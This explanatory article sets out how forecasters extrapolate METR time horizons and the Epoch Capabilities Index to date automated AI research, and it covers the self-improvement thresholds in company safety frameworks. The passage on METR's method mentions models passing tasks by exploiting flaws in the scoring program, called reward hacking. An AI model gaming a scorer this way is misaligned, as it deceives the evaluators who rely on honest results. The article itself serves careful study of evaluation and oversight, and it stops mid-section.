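# Forecasting when AI research will be automated by extrapolating capability trends

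## What is being forecast, and why is a date wanted in advance?

Automated AI research is AI research done by AI systems instead of the scientists and engineers who now build new models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forecasters often predict its arrival by extrapolation. They measure how capable successive models have been and extend the trend to the level at which they think a model could do the job. They disagree mostly about what to measure and what counts as doing the job.

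AI research involves more than programming. The research group Epoch AI divides it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the company's own use of AI agents. An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without a person typing each instruction. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every phase, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. "Automated" could therefore mean anything from "AI writes the code" to "AI runs the whole cycle", and a forecast date means little unless the forecaster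 specifies where in that range it applies.

Companies attach duties to this event because it could start a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which better models do better research, which yields better models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, warns that faster AI research could bring on every other danger the company tracks, including biological weapons, in quick succession. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raises a similar concern, that new risks could appear faster than the company's staff can find and contain them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that anyone who stole a model that can automate AI research, and had enough computing power, might quickly build far stronger ones.

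Defences against these things are slow to build. No company can install security that keeps out a well-funded state within a week of a worrying test result, and the safety frameworks already allow for this. OpenAI set a threshold below its highest one so that large investments in security and safety research would be well under way before a model reached the highest. Google sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if fast progress is using up the margin. Deciding whether the margin is wide enough requires a guess about how far models will advance before the next test, which is itself an extrapolation over months rather than years.

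Governments have begun to add requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Automated research bears most directly on loss of control. OpenAI wants the law to also require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown.

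### The thresholds

Two milestones recur in the forecasting literature. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", is about the Automated Coder (AC): the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI need not beat every engineer at every task. It is enough that the company, if it had to give up one or the other, would keep the AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a milestone in "AI 2027", is an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. SAR takes in the choice of ideas and the reading of results, which AC leaves out. (The group also forecasts a broader milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that is what it means by "AGI" in its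 charts.)

No company will face the choice that defines the Automated Coder, so nobody will directly observe AI reaching that milestone. Forecasters have to infer it from something they can measure.

The companies' own thresholds are worded differently from these and from one another. Anthropic's, in version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 8, 2026, has two alternative conditions. One is substitution: its models could replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and it has several parts:

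- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to advance at twice the earlier rate.
- The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect and also with the fastest sustained rate, over at least three generations of models, from the time before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
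- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration looks likely.

"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This requires much more than doubling what each researcher gets done, because research also needs computing power and other inputs that do not double when the staff's output does.

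Under the July revision, Anthropic's threshold is not met if AI tools make progress far faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress dry up and the overall pace stays level. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement, and it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model's coding skill could therefore rise exactly as predicted without Anthropic's second condition ever being met, so predicting acceleration from a forecast of skill requires a further argument.

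Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic's plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. For the whole industry, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research institute RAND. It commits to delaying development in particular cases, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but it has not promised to stop unconditionally.

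According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and the company was rewriting the framework that contains them in August 2026. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research and development (R&D). The leading indicator of Critical is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must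 halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

That is the strictest duty any of the three companies has written down, and it depends on an indicator that critics find vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that models are already superhuman at some narrow parts of research, so "superhuman research scientist" needs a criterion that OpenAI does not supply. The essay also notes that outside evaluators tested the model GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. The essay seems right at least on the first point. The lagging indicator is numerical, but nobody can confirm it until the acceleration has run for months.

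Version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) treats the two ideas as separate levels. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates; Google gives no figure for "substantially". It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google recommends RAND's third security level for acceleration and its fourth for automation, and stresses that the fourth makes sense only if the whole field adopts it. Google staff must also judge the remaining risk acceptable before an outside release or a high-risk internal use, but further development does not have to wait for that judgement.

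One forecast cannot serve all three companies because their thresholds differ. A doubled pace would meet the numerical part of Anthropic's test, OpenAI's requires five times the 2024 pace, and Google does not specify a number.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI also set itself the goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it declared that it had met the first goal, defining the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 researcher is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) under human supervision. No safety duty depends on these product goals, but they show that OpenAI's managers are planning around a date.

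### Why measurements arrive late

Testing each model as it comes, without a forecast, may be too late. A test can only begin once the model exists, and by then its developer may already be using it for research.

Testing then takes weeks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its own experiments, ran a few, and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, scored in a fixed way so that models can be compared. METR called the result a preliminary assessment.

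Full reviews take longer. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one describes its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the models of July 15, which METR thought had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. It came out on November 5, 113 days later. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every four months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that it is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. If that pace held, the best models' time horizon nearly doubled in those 113 days.

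The strongest models are also internal. A company can use a model for months before selling it, while outsiders usually draw their trend lines through public models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to study how much AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By extrapolating from the last public model to today, outsiders can roughly estimate what companies may already have, provided that internal models follow the same trend.

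### From measurements to a date

The usual forecast assumes exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. On an ordinary chart, this growth looks flat and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, so 1 hour is as far from 10 hours as 10 is from 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend.

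The recipe has four steps. The figures in the example are invented to keep the sums simple.

1. Measure the models. Say that the best one today has a time horizon of 20 hours. The weak point is the test. Its tasks may be unlike real research, and once the best models pass nearly all of them it no longer shows how good those models are. METR's researchers are up against this now, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title goes on to warn that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

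2. Fit a trend. Say that the horizon has doubled every four months. Here the weak point is the assumption that the past pace will hold, along with the choice of which past to use. Statisticians usually attach a confidence interval to such an estimate, which is a range computed by a method that would catch the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. The interval allows for scatter in the data. It does not allow for the possibility that growth is about to change speed.

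3. Choose a threshold value, for instance a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This is the step with the least evidence behind it, because nobody has yet seen which horizon goes with an Automated Coder. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut his own median estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one, because a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

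4. Read off the date. From 20 hours to 160 is three doublings, so the line arrives in twelve months. If the doubling time is really six months, it arrives in eighteen. The weak point is that errors from every earlier step end up in this one number, and so does the assumption that a model which reaches the value on a test can also do the job in a company. Careful forecasters give a spread of dates and quote its median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026 gave a median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland, although both had the same measurements in front of them.

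## How are the capability trends measured?

Most of these forecasts start from METR's time horizon. The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model.

### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with a suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of programming work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes about 8 hours. The remaining seven are open-ended machine-learning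 problems from a collection called RE-Bench, and METR counts each as eight hours long. A program scores every task, which makes models easy to compare but excludes work whose quality only a person can judge.

METR measures how long tasks take by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, work in the same environment as the AI agents, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the one-step tasks, because the usual setup adds several seconds of overhead. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary mean would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that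 the geometric mean predicts models' results better. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up. Often, fewer than half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. By METR's formula, its human testers would have a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low, because the pay scheme gave testers a reason to abandon hard tasks early and start others.

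METR then connects each model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop in which it works, and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks. It runs the model on the full suite several times, because a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Kwa and colleagues ran each task eight times. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a later figure of six, or about 1,000 runs per model. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but breakdowns and repairs stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

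In some runs, a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for signs of this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspect runs and correct the scores. METR counts every run as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

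The last step is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles, for example, cannot dominate the result.

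Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the human time lowers the number inside σ by 0.6. Both figures are invented, but the value of β is realistic.

| Human time for the task | Number inside σ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

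The curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so this model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

They then plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so using 80% instead of 50% lowers the line but barely changes its slope. They estimated the horizons without using release dates, so the method did not assume the exponential growth they found.

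The logistic curve is an assumption that isn't based on any theory of how models solve problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. Both curves rank the models in nearly the same order and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on that benchmark's human solution times and mix of problems.

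### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. The human time is used only to measure the task's difficulty. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, some of which the model completes far more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that this pattern is general when they re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI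 time horizons*. A model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw with the probability on the curve. A model that has failed a task once will therefore often fail it again, so retrying helps less than the 50% figure implies.

A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a software engineer's day of work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs draw on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who lack that familiarity. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

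Finally, many short tasks do not count as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, and the work could be split among 1,000 people. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split this way, as when a programmer debugs a complex system and each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

Companies that want to hand over work without checking it would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR does not report one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the measurement. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%.

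### How precise are the numbers?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With this suite, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The ends of this interval are about two doublings apart, or about eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The interval was wider under the original suite, from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

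METR computes these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, recomputes the horizon for each, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The intervals account for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but they treat the human times as exact. Those times are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the latest models. In TH1.1, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had times from people, and the other 26 had estimated times.

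*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, calculated how much the uncertainty in human task times matters. Including it widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking the failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because errors of this kind mostly shift all models' horizons together and leave the slope of the trend unchanged. Kwa and colleagues likewise have more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler names one exception. If METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, it would have understated the length of the long tasks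 relative to the short ones, which would change the slope. The public data can't show whether this happened.

The software used to run the tests can also affect the measured horizon. While preparing TH1.1, METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, and ran five models on the old tasks in both. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. All these changes were well within the confidence intervals, but they suggest how much a horizon can move when the model and tasks stay the same. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

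By then the best models were passing so many of the TH1.1 tasks that the suite was close to saturation. The 50% point on the curve is where a model succeeds as often as it fails. When a model passes most of even the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point precisely, and a handful of tasks can shift it a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she still thinks the jump makes her January forecasts look much too conservative.

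On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the TH1.1 task suite. It published no TH1.1 horizon for several other strong models of that spring, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the chart is not a complete record of the frontier. A forecaster whose threshold is a month of human work has to extrapolate the trend to ten times the longest horizon TH1.1 can reliably measure. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a new suite, TH2, with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

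### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula treats all doublings of task length alike. Going from two minutes to four moves a model's predicted success the same step down the curve as going from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. A task that only the best models solve gets a high difficulty, however long it takes people. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to see how difficulty for AI changes with the time people need. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model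 whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of the fit, they repeatedly fitted their curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Their predictions beat those of a standard logistic fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curves.

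Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch, but METR's recordings of its human testers offer a possible cause. Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for a model.

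This hardly changes the latest horizons, but it matters for extrapolation. METR's human times end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for longer tasks. If difficulty levelled off between a week and a month of human work, horizons would rise sharply while the models improved at their ordinary pace. If it rose faster, horizons would stall. Nobody can tell from a straight line through shorter tasks whether either will happen.

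Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit, the result almost matched METR's published chart, and was closer to it than their own improved horizons were. METR's straight line may therefore track a general ability to solve these tasks better than it tracks human time. They do not dispute the steady growth in the chart, but their work casts doubt on reading the vertical axis in minutes and hours. Forecasters need that reading to say that a certain number of hours is enough for a certain job.

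### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and doesn't use the time humans take on tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method it grew out of. A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most, until models score near 100%. But if some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer one is. A chain of such overlaps makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

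The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the same shape as METR's:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 points, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates models of nearly equal ability more sharply, but over a narrower range. Its expected score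 rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points, compared with about 35 points for WeirdML.

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. It has also switched to Bayesian statistics, which yield a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change.

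On an ordinary chart, the time horizon curves steeply upwards, while the best ECI scores rise roughly in a straight line. These trends are compatible because the ECI already works like a logarithm. Its formula has C where METR's has log h, so each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

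In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, if a model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, its successor a year later should score about 95%, which shows how quickly a steep benchmark saturates. By Epoch's rough conversion, 14 points equals 2.8 doublings of the time horizon, or one every 130 days. METR's figure for the period since 2023 was 131 days. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the conversion rate itself came from comparing the two measures.

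Epoch does not use release dates when it fits the index, so the formula does not force the trend over time to be a straight line. Over a longer period, one line is not enough. An earlier Epoch analysis, which the website Tech Jack Solutions summarised, fitted two lines, with slopes of about 8.2 points a year until early 2024 and about 15.5 afterwards.

The latest scores are above the recent trend. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The eight-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 is only approximate, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and a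 model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. Anthropic also computes its own version of the index.

A single score hides differences between kinds of ability. Astra had the highest score on Epoch's mathematics index, at 170, but on the software engineering index it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The software score is arguably more relevant to forecasting automated AI research. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, replaces the single ability in the formula with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both people and models.

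The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests and choose which scores to publish. Epoch counters the selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it cannot fully correct for the tuning. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, tune more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

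## How does a doubling time become a date?

A forecaster counts how many doublings separate today's best time horizon from the threshold and multiplies that number by the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Three doublings would bring that to 96 hours and four to 192, so a threshold of one working month (167 hours) is between three and four doublings away.

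The exact number comes from the equation for exponential growth. If the horizon is h₀ on the date t₀ and doubles every D days, then on a later date t it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀) / D)

The crossing date is the t at which h(t) equals the threshold horizon, H. Dividing both sides by h₀ leaves 2^((t − t₀) / D) = H / h₀. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of doublings. Multiplying it by D gives the wait in days, so

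crossing date = t₀ + D × log₂(H / h₀)

For Opus 4.6, H / h₀ is 167 / 12, or 13.9, and its base-2 logarithm is 3.8. With a doubling time of 131 days, the wait is 3.8 × 131, or about 498 days, which ends in June 2027.

The equation also gives a doubling time from two measurements. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) mentioned that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings, so each doubling took about three and a half months.

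The extrapolation assumes that growth stays exponential. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that fit is evidence only about those years. Kwa and colleagues dated each model by its public announcement, so June 2027 is when a public model should reach the threshold, and its developer may have had it for months by then. Because models are released one at a time, the first one past 167 hours could come out somewhat before or after the trend line reaches that level.

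### One threshold, many dates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The figures differ partly because growth seems to have sped up and partly because the mix of tasks changed. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, the 89-day doubling time leads to January 2027 and the 196-day one to February 2028. The choice of period therefore moves the date by 13 months, even with the same model and threshold.

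The 12-hour estimate is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This table shows when the line reaches 167 hours if it starts from the central estimate or from either end of that interval.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours (5.0 doublings) | From 12 hours (3.8 doublings) | From 66 hours (1.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
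| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

In the 131-day row, the interval on the starting value alone gives dates from the end of July 2026 to November 2027, a range of almost 16 months.

That interval is so wide because the test had few tasks that were too hard for Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the central estimate but 2.5 above it, because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a low value but very few long ones to rule out a high value.

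Choices in the analysis matter more as a suite saturates. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described an error in its regularization, a setting that holds a fitted curve back from extreme shapes. Fixing the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the crossing date by up to six weeks at 131 days per doubling. (The 12-hour figure already includes the correction.)

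The date also depends on which model the forecaster starts from. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is five doublings short of a month. With 131-day doublings from that point, the horizon reaches the threshold in early September 2027 instead of June. The dates differ because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, when 131-day doublings from Opus 4.5 would have given about 8. A forecaster who starts from the newest record-holder treats its whole lead over the trend as lasting progress, though some of it may be luck in the measurement. Forecasters usually avoid this by starting from the fitted line, which averages over many models but is slow to reflect a real increase in growth.

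### Which input matters most?

An error in the starting horizon adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, so it shifts the forecast date by the same number of days however distant the threshold is. An error in the doubling time recurs in every doubling, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Over 3.8 doublings, that range gives dates from March to October 2027, a spread of less than seven months. Uncertainty in the starting value produces a much larger spread at this threshold, almost 16 months. Reaching a threshold of a working year, about 2,000 hours, from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings. The spread from the doubling time then grows to 13 months, while the spread from the starting value stays at 16. The two are equal at a threshold of about 5,400 hours, or 2.7 years of human work.

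This comparison understates the uncertainty in the doubling time, though, because the interval of 107 to 161 days assumes that 2023 is the right year to start from. If a forecaster can't decide between the 89-day and 196-day figures, the two inputs matter equally at about 260 hours, which is only a month and a half of work. Beyond that, the choice of trend matters more.

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that it doesn't matter whether the true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should watch the slope instead. For that gap the argument holds. Going from 12 to 16 hours is 0.4 of a doubling, or less than eight weeks. But the measurement leaves open a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and for a threshold of one month that range matters more than the statistical error in the slope.

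The re-analysis by ErnestScribbler also found that uncertainty about the horizons affects the date more than uncertainty about the doubling time. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the date in the 131-day example about five months earlier or later. A 10% change in the doubling time would move it seven weeks over 3.8 doublings, and every variation in the re-analysis changed the doubling time by less than that.

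### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose the real requirement is two months instead of one. The number of doublings becomes log₂(2H / h₀), which equals log₂(H / h₀) + 1, so the forecast date is exactly one doubling time later, whatever the values of H and h₀. Going from two months to four adds another doubling time.

Large disagreements about the threshold therefore lead to fairly small disagreements about the date. A forecaster who requires a horizon of a working year and one who requires only a month differ by a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. Their dates are 15 months apart if each doubling takes 131 days, and 23 months apart if it takes 196. Requiring higher reliability also delays the date. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, requiring a month at 80% instead of 50% adds between 2 and 2.6 doublings, or nine to eleven months at the 131-day pace.

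The later doublings may take less or more time than the earlier ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well and can nearly always divide one that takes several years. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size by dividing them up, and the doublings from two weeks to a year would take almost no time. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. The later doublings could also be harder, since Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Most of the range from 12 to 167 hours lies beyond that point.

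### Combining the uncertainties

The corners of the table give a range that is far too wide, because each combines two extreme inputs. October 2028, for example, requires both a starting horizon at the bottom of its interval and slow growth. If each had a one in 40 chance and they were independent, both would happen in one in 1,600 cases. Varying one input at a time, however, gives a range that is too narrow.

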